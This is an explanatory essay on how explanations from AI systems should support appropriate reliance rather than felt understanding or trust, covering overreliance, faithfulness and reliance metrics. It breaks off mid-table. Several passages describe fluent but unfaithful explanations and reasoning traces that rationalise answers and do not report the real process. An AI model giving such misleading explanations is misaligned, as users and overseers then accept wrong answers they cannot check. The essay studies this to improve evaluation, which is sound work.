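# Explanations that support appropriate reliance on AI, rather than perceived understanding or trust

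## What does it mean for an explanation to support appropriate reliance?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that tries to make the output of AI systems intelligible to the people who use, build or regulate them. Much of it concerns machine-learning models that are too complicated for anyone to read directly. A model takes in a loan application, a scan or a long document and returns an answer with no indication of how it was produced. An explanation is whatever the system, or a second program that analyses it, supplies with the answer to show how the model reached it.

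Engineers use explanations to find faults in a model, auditors to check that it complies with the law, and scientists to learn from patterns it has picked up. An explanation that serves these purposes well may do little for the narrower purpose of helping a person decide whether to act on a particular answer.

Suppose an office manager wants to cancel a cleaning contract before it renews, and asks an AI assistant for the last day she can give notice. Under the contract, that day is 30 September. The assistant replies with a date and, beneath it, either a fluent justification or the cancellation clause itself, copied from page 14. The justification is that the contract renews on 1 January and requires two months' notice, so her letter has to arrive by 31 October. She then has to decide whether to put the assistant's date in her calendar.

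### The AI-advised decision and its outcomes

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes an AI-advised decision in two steps. An AI system receives one instance of a task and makes a recommendation, possibly with an explanation. A person then weighs the features of the task, the recommendation and any explanation, and makes the final decision. Experimenters often add a step at the start, in which participants give their own answer before they see the AI's and may revise theirs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this design in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed.

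The manager's choice has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the advice is right and whether she takes it.

| | She accepts the date | She rejects the date |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right (30 September) | Appropriate reliance: she cancels in time | Underreliance: she searches the contract needlessly, or acts on a wrong date of her own |
| The advice is wrong (31 October) | Overreliance: she misses the deadline | Appropriate rejection: she still has to find the right date |

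Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. A common definition of appropriate reliance is accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the AI could be expected to do better at the time of the decision, since a sensible decision can turn out badly. People can avoid underreliance by accepting all advice, or overreliance by rejecting it all, so an explanation that merely makes them more accepting reduces one error but increases the other. Labeling advice right or wrong also assumes that the question has a right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, points out that personal and moral questions may not have one.

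Avoiding both errors matters because it could let a person and an AI do better together than either does alone, which researchers call complementary performance. Doing better than only one of them is easy. If the manager is right 70 per cent of the time unaided and the assistant 90 per cent, she can reach 90 per cent by always copying it, without contributing anything herself.

Fok and Weld work through a case where the person does contribute. The task is to sort images into 1,000 possible classes, and the AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, but its explanations let people tell perfectly when it is right. Avery, who scores 80 per cent alone, accepts the AI's right answers and works out the rest unaided, for an expected accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. Blake, who scores 50 per cent alone, does the same and reaches 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. These calculations assume that the images the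 AI gets wrong are no harder for people than the others, which may not be true in practice. Both people beat the AI and their own unaided scores, and both use the advice almost flawlessly, but Avery scores much higher than Blake. Appropriate reliance describes how a person uses advice, so people can rely on an AI equally well and still differ in complementary performance, which describes how well the person and the AI do together.

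### Feeling, trust and behaviour

After reading the fluent explanation, the manager may feel that she understands where 31 October came from, think better of the assistant, or write the date in her calendar. These effects are easy to confuse. A researcher can ask about her understanding and trust in a questionnaire, and can observe her reliance by watching what she does. To find out whether that reliance was appropriate, the researcher also needs to check the date against the contract.

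In *Trust in automation*, a review that much later work builds on, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They treat trust as an attitude, using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour, and it also depends on factors other than trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. Another may have little faith in the controller but leave it running because she has even less faith in her own skill. Raees and Papangelis also observe that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

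Even acceptance can mislead an observer. If the manager already had 31 October in mind, she and the assistant merely agreed, and her acceptance is little evidence of how she weighed the advice. She may not have weighed it at all. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites earlier evidence that people who agree with an AI's conclusion can become less critical of its reasoning.

### Kinds of explanation

Most research on AI-advised decisions uses local explanations, which concern a single answer, rather than global ones, which describe the whole model. A feature-importance explanation marks the parts of the input that most influenced the output, often by highlighting words. One way to find these words is to delete each word in turn and measure how much the output changes. An example-based explanation shows similar cases, here perhaps other cleaning contracts with their notice dates. A counterfactual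 explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the answer. For example, if the contract had renewed in March, the notice date would have been in December.

Other explanations consist of connected text. A written rationale is a free-form argument for the answer, like the manager's fluent paragraph. Sun (2026) notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that a rationale may contain information absent from the input. A quoted source reproduces the passage that should support the answer. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model produces before its final answer. Researchers first elicited these traces mainly to make models more accurate, but users can also read them as explanations.

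An explanation can convince people without accurately describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, and plausible to the degree that people find it convincing. For example, a second program trained on explanations that people have written will produce human-sounding accounts of the model's answers, but these may have nothing to do with how the model reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

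Reasoning traces are open to the same doubt. Sun cites several studies suggesting that a coherent trace may rationalise an answer rather than record how the model reached it, even though the trace comes before the answer. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. For example, they delete the highlighted words and check whether the model's confidence falls, or plant a cue that sways the answer and check whether the cue appears in the trace. Sun trained models to do better on particular tests and found that the gains did not consistently carry over to others. Faithfulness is therefore clearly defined, but researchers have not yet agreed on a single way to measure it.

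A faithful explanation need not be a good argument for the answer either. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu, who warns against confusing the two. The cancellation clause is a good argument for 30 September whether or not the assistant used it. An exact account of the assistant's internal calculations could be faithful without helping the manager work out her deadline.

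Jacovi and Goldberg describe an invented system whose explanations highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the more sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, even though the highlights misdescribe the model every time. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that users' performance is no evidence of faithfulness. The example also shows that an explanation can improve decisions without being faithful.

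### From automation to explainable AI

The idea that people should rely on a machine only as much as is warranted predates XAI. It comes from human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems such as cockpits and control rooms. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) names three ways that people use automation badly. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or bias their decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation, commonly because of false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers, rather than operators, automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

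Lee and See opened their review with examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills, by contrast, rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided.

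Their remedy was to calibrate trust, so that it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds that level and distrust falls short of it. Calibration is a coarse standard, so they added resolution, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and specificity, which is whether trust is tied to particular functions and moments or only to the system overall. These refinements matter because the office manager may know, correctly, that the assistant gets nine dates in ten right, trust it to that degree, and still not know whether the date it gave her today is wrong.

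Lee and See's first piece of advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They believed that appropriate trust could let a person and a machine together outperform either alone. To achieve appropriate trust, they recommended showing the automation's past performance, simplifying its algorithms, and revealing intermediate results in a form operators could follow.

Researchers in explainable AI adopted the hope behind that advice, that people who could see how a system worked would know how much to rely on it. In 2016 DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency, launched a programme that did much to define the field. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis, quotes the programme's aim of enabling users to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. According to *Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms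 and some Related Ethical Questions* (2019), the programme aimed to develop technologies that would explain individual decisions, convey a system's strengths and weaknesses, and give users a sense of how it would behave in future.

The aim of helping people trust AI "appropriately" has not always carried over into practice. One of the definitions of XAI in the survey *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) requires explanations to make algorithmic decisions "trusted and easily understandable by humans", with no condition that the decisions deserve trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021) set out to help people see when they could trust a game-playing agent that had learned by trial and error. Their main result was a statistically significant rise in users'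 trust and acceptance. Whether that rise is good depends on how much trust and acceptance the agent deserved.

Fok and Weld propose a different standard, which is the thesis examined here. An explanation helps a decision maker to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer against the evidence for it, with no more time and effort than they are willing to spend. People who have such an explanation should accept right answers and reject wrong ones, whether or not it describes the model's inner workings. By this standard, the clause is a better explanation for the office manager than the paragraph. If the assistant answers 31 October and the clause beneath gives 30 September, she can catch the error by reading one sentence, provided the quotation is genuine and no later amendment has replaced the clause.

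## Why do felt understanding and reported trust not show that an explanation helps?

A researcher could compare the office manager's two explanations by asking her about them. She might sincerely say that the fluent paragraph made the answer clear and that she trusts it, even though the date in her calendar is still a month too late. Researchers in explainable AI often rely on such questions, and several experiments have compared people's answers with what they can do.

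### Questionnaires and prediction tests

A typical questionnaire asks people how far they agree with a statement. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) measured perceived understanding with the statement "I understand how the model works" and perceived trust with a similar one about trust in the model's prediction. Participants rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Longer questionnaires use several statements. The widely used Explanation Satisfaction Scale, for example, includes items on whether an explanation is detailed and complete enough. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that this scale lacks psychometric validation, meaning evidence that its items measure what they are supposed to.

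Other researchers test understanding instead of asking about it. In forward simulation, people see an input, usually with an explanation, and predict what the model will output. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Researchers may also ask people to pick which of several inputs will get the highest output, or to describe the model's rule in their own words.

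In forward simulation, people predict the AI's answer. This is a more reliable test than a questionnaire, because a wrong prediction counts as wrong however confident the person feels. But it is still a proxy task, a simplified substitute for the decision the explanation is meant to support, which is whether to accept the AI's answer.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists had reason to doubt self-rated understanding well before explainable AI became a field. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday objects and phenomena, then had them explain some. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the same effect, describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as zippers and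 can openers. For four of the items, they wrote step-by-step causal explanations, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. Then they rated their understanding again.

Across several versions of this procedure, people claimed to understand more before trying to explain than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found that people overestimated their understanding of causal mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, the plots of films, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, likewise describe adults as much more accurate about their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures than about their knowledge of causal mechanisms.

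One suggested cause is that people mistake knowing the names of parts for knowing how the parts work together. Someone who can point to a zipper's slider and teeth may feel she knows how the zipper closes. A feature-importance explanation can lead to the same mistake because it lists the inputs that mattered without showing how the model combined them.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues adapted the procedure to such explanations. Participants played private lenders on a fictional platform, where a machine-learning model predicted each applicant's risk of default. A table showed 16 loan requests at a time, with values that had raised the predicted risk in red and values that had lowered it in blue. One group of 107 people worked alone online, and a moderator supervised another 40. They explored the table, described in writing how the model behaved, answered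 eight questions about what it would predict, and saw how they had done. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7.

| Participants had just... | Online, mean rating | Supervised, mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| seen predictions without explanations | 4.33 | (stage omitted) |
| explored the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| described how the model behaves | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| answered the prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
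| seen their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings, and the results then lowered them to below their starting level. Online participants had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, and supervised participants 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. Both groups had therefore learned something, but Chromik and colleagues did not test anyone who had seen only the predictions, so the explanations may not have been the reason.

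The ratings fell at a different point than the original theory suggests. Writing a description lowered them significantly only in the supervised group, and answering the questions did not lower them significantly in either group. Most of the online group's drop came only after they had seen their scores, and a poor score would lower many people's confidence. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, instead summarises the experiment as showing that people consistently feel they understand less once they have to apply what they know.

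Researchers also disagree about why people rate their understanding lower after trying to explain something. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) reports three preregistered studies in which people who tried to explain one thing then said they knew less about unrelated things. For instance, after trying to explain a zipper, they felt less sure how snow forms. Ratings may therefore fall partly because people lose confidence in general, rather than because they discover a particular gap. This weakens the usual account of how the illusion works, but it does not make the earlier ratings more accurate. Chromik's online participants got two thirds of the test wrong and, until they saw the results, rated their understanding about as highly as before.

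People may feel they understand an explanation because they understand what it states, and overlook what it leaves out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants found explanations easiest when they understood the stated information well but did poorly on questions about what the explanation left out. People also commonly mistake an explanation of one prediction for a description of the model's behaviour in general, an error that *Explanation Navigator* (2026) aims to correct.

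Researchers who rely on self-reports can also miss a real improvement. The 2022 survey describes a study in which people could predict a model's behavior better after seeing its inner workings, but did not feel they understood it significantly better.

### Explanations without content

If ratings depended on how informative an explanation is, an uninformative one should earn little trust. Social psychologists had already found that people are more willing to grant a request that comes with a reason, even when the reason contains no information. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested whether empty explanations have a similar effect on trust in a nutrition recommender. They gave one group of participants real explanations, another no explanations, and a third "placebic" explanations, which were phrased as reasons but contained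 no information. The study had 30 participants in total. For the office manager, a placebic explanation might be that the assistant had worked out the date by analysing her contract.

In an experiment with only 30 participants, placebic explanations, which are worded like reasons but give no useful information, produced about as much reported trust as real ones. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, so it does not show that the two are equally persuasive. The result is still a reason to include a placebic group in studies of trust, because comparing an explanation with no explanation cannot separate the effect of its information from the effect of being given a reason.

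### Predicting the model and making the decision

Baer and colleagues compared ratings with performance while controlling how accurate the explanations were. They asked 200 people to predict whether an AI would put a jagged line in Class A or Class B. The class depended on a short stretch of the line containing either a peak or a valley, which random fluctuations made hard to spot. A heat map highlighted where to look, but not which class the line belonged to. The researchers used no real AI and generated the lines and labels themselves, so they knew the correct explanation and could shift the highlighted region away from it by a chosen amount.

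Each participant saw heat maps that overlapped the correct region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, they made 20 predictions without it. Average accuracy was 69.0, 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent respectively, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Even with perfectly correct heat maps, many people scored close to chance.

Self-rated understanding fell much less. With fully correct explanations, 59 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. This fell to 40 per cent at 70 per cent overlap and 37 per cent at 55 per cent overlap, although predictions at both levels were little better than coin flips. Averaged over the four groups, the five questionnaire items correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83), but their correlation with accuracy was at most 0.24. People who liked one aspect of an explanation tended to like the others,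 whether or not they could use the explanation.

Ratings were somewhat informative when the explanations were fully correct, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43, but most correlations were close to zero when the explanations were less correct. The exact figures are uncertain because these analyses were exploratory and each group had only about 50 people. In practice, users seldom know how faithful an explanation is, so they cannot tell whether their sense of understanding is accurate.

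Different tests of understanding can give different results as well. In the group with fully correct heat maps, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. When Baer and colleagues asked them what pattern the AI used, 12 named the right one, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported none. Some of the other 11 may have known the pattern but been unable to put it into words. Others may have learned a trick for using the heat map without working out the pattern.

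A person who can predict the AI may still be no better at deciding when to follow it. Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and Glassman (2020) tested this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, with two online experiments and an in-person think-aloud study. Some participants used an AI's explanations to predict its judgements about the nutritional content of meals, while others received its recommendations and made the judgements themselves. Performance on the prediction task did not predict performance on the decision task. People's ratings of trust and preference did not predict their performance either, even when they gave those ratings during the decision task.

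Their experiments show that proxy measures can mislead, but not how often, because they covered only one kind of decision. Baer and colleagues accept that people who do well at predicting the AI (forward simulation) may not make better decisions, but defend the test as a minimal requirement. They argue that if an explanation does not help people predict the AI in a simple laboratory task, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

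That is reasonable for a heat map, which is meant to show what the model is doing. It is less convincing for evidence about the answer itself. The cancellation clause would not help the office manager predict what the assistant would say about a different contract, so she would do badly on a forward simulation test, even though she could use the clause to reject the answer of 31 October.

### Explanations written by language models

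Language models can easily produce explanations that read well, and researchers still judge explanations by how people feel about them. Truss and colleagues tested whether a language model could help people read the charts that explainable-AI tools produce, many of which are hard to follow without training. In August 2026, they showed charts from seven scenarios, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards, to 128 people recruited online. Everyone saw each chart once by itself and once with a text that GPT-5.6 Sol had written about it.

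With the text, perceived understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on the five-point scale and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01, both statistically significant increases. People with less experience of explainable-AI tools reported larger gains. This may be because they had the most to learn, or because they overestimated how much the text helped them. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a 2024 survey, cites evidence that novices benefit less from explanations than experts do and are more prone to "illusory satisfaction".

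In the experiment, nearly all of the rise in trust was statistically associated with the rise in perceived understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that this would fit either a real improvement in understanding or an illusion of one. The experiment cannot show which it was, because no participant had to answer a question about a chart or decide whether a prediction was right.

Some of the texts also gave people a reason to trust the tool that had little to do with reading the chart. The researchers had instructed the model to include relevant improvements in accuracy where possible. Its text about the circuit board included a result from an earlier study, in which heat maps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. This was one of the two scenarios with the largest gains on both ratings. A good track record is a sensible reason to trust a tool in general, but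 people saw it only in the version with the text, and it could not show whether the tool was right about that particular board.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked participants to read a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, together with its explanations, and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. The researchers could check these estimates because they knew which answers were correct and how confident the model had been internally. This let them measure calibration, here whether people's confidence matched the model's actual accuracy, and discrimination, whether people were more confident in the right answers than in the wrong ones.

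People shown the model's ordinary explanations overestimated how often it was right. Longer explanations made them more confident, but the answers were no more accurate and people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then rewrote the explanations to express more doubt where the model's internal confidence was lower. People's calibration and discrimination both improved. Their confidence had been a poor guide because the original explanations gave them little information about whether an answer was right. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions than the ones in these experiments. An explanation's length may still sway readers, though, and that would matter most on the questions newer models continue to get wrong.

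### Warranted and unwarranted trust

An increase in trust is good or bad depending on what caused it. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg (2021) make this point in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, where they treat trust as relative to a "contract", meaning a particular thing the user counts on the system to do. A system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can do that thing. Trust is warranted if it results from the system's trustworthiness, and unwarranted otherwise.

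Suppose the assistant had given the office manager the right date. Her trust would have been warranted if she trusted the answer because the quoted clause supported it, but not if she trusted it because the paragraph was well written, since she would then have trusted an equally well-written paragraph with the wrong date.

This distinction suggests an experiment in which researchers make a system more or less trustworthy, keep everything else as similar as possible, and see whether people's trust changes accordingly. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) reports a similar study, in which participants judged a system that answered questions about images and explained its answers in ordinary language. The researchers secretly gave the system only greyscale versions of some images, so it had no information about their colours. Explanations generally made the system seem more competent whether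 or not it had colour information, although they should have helped participants notice when that information was missing.

Even if the manager has good reason to trust the assistant, she can't tell from that whether today's date is right. A trust score averaged over many answers also can't show whether she would have noticed a wrong one.

### What self-reports can show

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that an explanation cannot help people who refuse to use it, as happened with the automatic controllers in the paper mills that Lee and See describe. People's opinions of a tool are related to whether they take it up. In a 1989 study of office software, Fred Davis found that ratings of usefulness correlated at 0.63 with how much people said they currently used a program. In a second experiment, the ratings correlated at 0.85 with how much people expected to use one. Both measures of use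 were self-reported, but the results give designers a reason to care what users think.

Ratings are also the natural way to study satisfaction, frustration and willingness to continue, because these partly concern how people feel. A poor rating can reveal a practical problem. Truss and colleagues' participants gave one especially dense chart, shown without any text, only 3.11 out of 5 for understanding. A designer would have good reason to revise or replace such a chart, since people may well ignore an explanation they cannot understand.

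Adoption is an advantage only if the tool improves what people do. If an explanation leads more people to use an assistant that is often wrong, and doesn't help them catch its mistakes, it will spread those mistakes further. Even experienced users may report high satisfaction with such an assistant, because they have no reason to rate it lower for errors they never discover.

Questionnaires can therefore support claims about attitudes, and forward simulation can support claims about how well people predict a model, but neither can show that an explanation leads to appropriate reliance. For high-stakes uses, Truss and colleagues themselves recommend comprehension checks, error-detection tasks and measures of reliance. Ratings can still help when two explanations let people catch the same number of errors in the same time, because a designer should then normally choose the one people prefer.

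## How is appropriate reliance measured?

Questionnaires cannot show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, so many researchers record what people do with its advice. The easiest thing to count is how often people follow it, but this count does not separate correct advice from incorrect advice. An office manager who always follows her AI assistant, for example, will accept its wrong dates along with its right ones.

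### Why agreement with the AI is not enough

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested several kinds of explanation on 236 people who estimated house prices with an AI's help. One group saw point counterfactuals, which described one altered version of the house that the AI would have valued at 50,000 less. A second saw interval counterfactuals, which gave a range for each feature, such as "a living area of 90 to 100 square metres" instead of "95 square metres". A third saw feature-importance scores, and a fourth saw no explanation.

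After 40 rounds with feedback, participants chose whether to estimate the price of each of 30 more houses themselves or let the AI do it. Larger errors lowered their score, and a higher score improved their chance of winning a gift card. When participants could see all ten features of each house, those in the interval group chose the AI significantly more often than those who had seen no explanations. When the researchers hid three of the features, the groups did not differ significantly.

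Röber and colleagues call the increase "demonstrated trust" and prefer it to self-reported trust, which they consider unreliable. Relying on the AI more may well have been sensible, since people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the experiment had only one AI, with one level of accuracy, and they acknowledge that they would have to vary the accuracy to find out whether the trust was warranted. Participants also chose whether to rely on the AI before they saw its estimate for the house in question, so their choices measure how willing they were to hand over the task, not whether they could recognise a bad estimate. An explanation that persuaded everyone to choose the AI for every house would get the highest possible score for demonstrated trust.

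The first 20 rounds of the same experiment are more informative. People saw the AI's estimate before giving their own, and the interval group came significantly closer to the true prices than the group without explanations. Their decisions were better, but they may have just stayed closer to the AI's estimates in general, without getting any better at noticing when an estimate was wrong.

### Overreliance and underreliance rates

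To separate good acceptances from bad ones, researchers sort the cases by whether the advice was right. They can then calculate two error rates:

- Overreliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice
- Underreliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions about contracts, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Alone, they get 60 right, and the AI gets 80 right. One group sees explanation A with the advice, and the other sees explanation B. Both groups start from the same first answers, and nobody changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

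| | Cases | Finally correct with A | Finally correct with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 | 27 | 24 |
| Only the person right | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 82 |

People who see explanation A agree with the AI 95 times, compared with 86 times for explanation B. A researcher who counted agreement would choose A, but people get 82 answers right with B and only 79 with A. The AI gets 80 right on its own, so people who see B outperform it, while those who see A would have done better to copy all its answers.

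With explanation A, people accept 18 of the 20 wrong answers (90 per cent) and reject 3 of the 80 right ones (about 4 per cent). With explanation B, they accept 12 of the wrong answers (60 per cent) and reject 6 of the right ones (7.5 per cent). People rely on the AI more with A, but their reliance is more appropriate with B because they make 18 errors in total rather than 21.

Other researchers use the same names for different fractions. Raees and Papangelis count overreliance only when someone gives up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and they divide by all the cases in which the person and the AI first disagreed. This gives an overreliance rate of 8 out of 40, or 20 per cent, with explanation A and 5 per cent with explanation B. Neither formula is wrong, but a reader comparing rates from two experiments without checking the denominators could think that 90 per cent and 20 per cent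 describe different behaviour.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

In both groups, ten of the wrong acceptances came from questions where the person had already given the same wrong answer before seeing the AI's. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) argues that such cases reveal little about reliance, because the person may have kept her own answer. If she abandons an answer that she and the AI shared, she has relied on neither herself nor the AI. The paper also draws an ethical distinction between an AI that leads a doctor to abandon a correct diagnosis and one that fails to correct a mistake the doctor would have made anyway.

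They therefore leave out every case in which the first answer matches the advice, and calculate two measures from the rest:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases in which the person switches to the AI's right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases in which the person keeps her right answer ÷ cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong

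With explanation A, relative AI reliance is 27 out of 30, or 90 per cent, and relative self-reliance is 2 out of 10, or 20 per cent. With explanation B, both are 80 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues keep the two figures separate so that an organisation can set a minimum for each based on its legal, ethical or performance requirements. A hospital might reject any tool that often led doctors to abandon correct diagnoses, even if it corrected more mistakes than it caused.

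The two percentages alone are not enough to determine which explanation leads to more correct answers, because that also depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. In the example, the number correct is 50 + 30 × RAIR + 10 × RSR. Explanation A's 10-point lead in relative AI reliance gives it three more correct answers, while explanation B's 60-point lead in relative self-reliance gives it six more. If people had been right and the AI wrong in only 4 cases instead of 10, A would have led to slightly more correct answers. Researchers who report the two percentages should therefore also report the number of cases behind each.

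It helps to report both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, because the first alone can make an explanation look successful when it also lowers the second. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people whose explanations included similar examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw only feature-based explanations, by an estimated 0.3 to 32.9 per cent. But their relative self-reliance was lower than that of people who saw no explanation, by 1.0 to 24.6 per cent. The comparison groups differ and the ranges are wide, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

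Some researchers report the share of all cases in which people accepted right advice or rejected wrong advice. This percentage can rise even when people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and people accept 70 per cent of its advice at random, they respond appropriately in 62 per cent of cases. If they accept 90 per cent at random, the figure rises to 74 per cent.

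*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations in ordinary language increased overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people received a single combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when the system broke the advice down. Yet people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

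### Judging the outcome or the strategy

All these measures depend on knowing which advice was right. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance, and they object that nobody can know whether it was appropriate until the outcome is known. By this standard, a patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky outcome relied inappropriately, even though they did not choose badly.

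Another objection is that identical decisions can receive opposite grades. Suppose two loan applicants have the same details and the AI predicts that both will repay, but one repays and the other defaults. A lender who followed the AI's advice and approved both loans is graded as relying on it appropriately for the applicant who repaid and inappropriately for the one who defaulted, although she had no information that could distinguish them.

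Fok and Weld prefer strategy-graded reliance, which judges reliance appropriate if a person accepts advice when the AI can be expected to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. If she is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 99.999 per cent, she should follow its advice when she is unsure, and doing so is still appropriate in the rare case where the advice turns out to be wrong.

What a person should expect from working with an AI depends on what she knows. If she knows only her own track record and the AI's, her best strategy is to always follow whichever is better, so she can never outscore the better of the two. She can do better if she knows something about the particular case. Experienced photographers override automatic exposure when they photograph snow, because they know that snow makes it inaccurate. The AI's answer can also help her decide whether to rely on it.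 If an AI almost never raises false alarms, she can accept its alarms and focus on checking the cases it marks as safe. The AI's explanation may also help, though Fok and Weld argue that explanations rarely do unless they help people verify the answer.

Another weakness of outcome grading is that people get credit for rejecting a wrong answer even if they replace it with another wrong answer. With 1,000 possible classes, this happens often. In the image-sorting example, Avery does it on 18 per cent of the images and Blake on 45 per cent. Their outcome-graded reliance is still equally close to perfect, although Avery scores 82 per cent and Blake 55. Fok and Weld suggest that researchers use the strategy-graded definition or drop the term "appropriate reliance", and judge a person and an AI mainly by how well they perform together.

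The objections about luck are strongest when someone judges a single decision. Over many cases with randomly assigned groups, luck should even out, so researchers can still use outcome-graded measures to tell whether one explanation works better than another. These measures cannot show how much better people could have done, because even a perfect decision maker would accept some wrong advice on an unpredictable task. Luck matters much less for a question like the manager's, because the contract determines the answer.

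Strategy grading is difficult in practice because researchers have to estimate how likely the advice was to be right given what the person knew, whereas they can look up whether it was right. People who try to follow the strategy can also misjudge their own ability relative to the AI's and do worse than either could have alone.

### Relying at the wrong rate, or on the wrong answers

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to grade strategies by calculation. It begins with a puzzle in the usual definitions. A person who does worse with an AI than the AI does alone seems to have followed it too little, yet experimenters often find that most of her lost accuracy came from accepting its mistakes. For example, people using Explanation A would have scored higher by copying every AI answer, but 8 of their 11 avoidable errors came from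 accepting wrong advice.

To resolve this, Guo and colleagues distinguish how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. They define the reliance level as the probability that someone ends up with the AI's answer when it differs from her own. They then compare four scores:

- The baseline, R₀, is the better of the AI's score and the person's unaided score.
- The rational benchmark, R, is the expected score of an ideal decision maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's, and always chooses the answer more likely to be right.
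- The constrained benchmark, Rₘ, is the best score such a decision maker could get if she had to follow the AI as often as the real people did.
- B is the score that the real people achieved.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline, R − R₀, is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

- Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)
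- Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong cases.

In the example of 100 questions, an ideal decision maker would always know whether the person or the AI was right when they disagreed. She would follow the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements and score 90, ten more than the baseline of 80.

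| | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|
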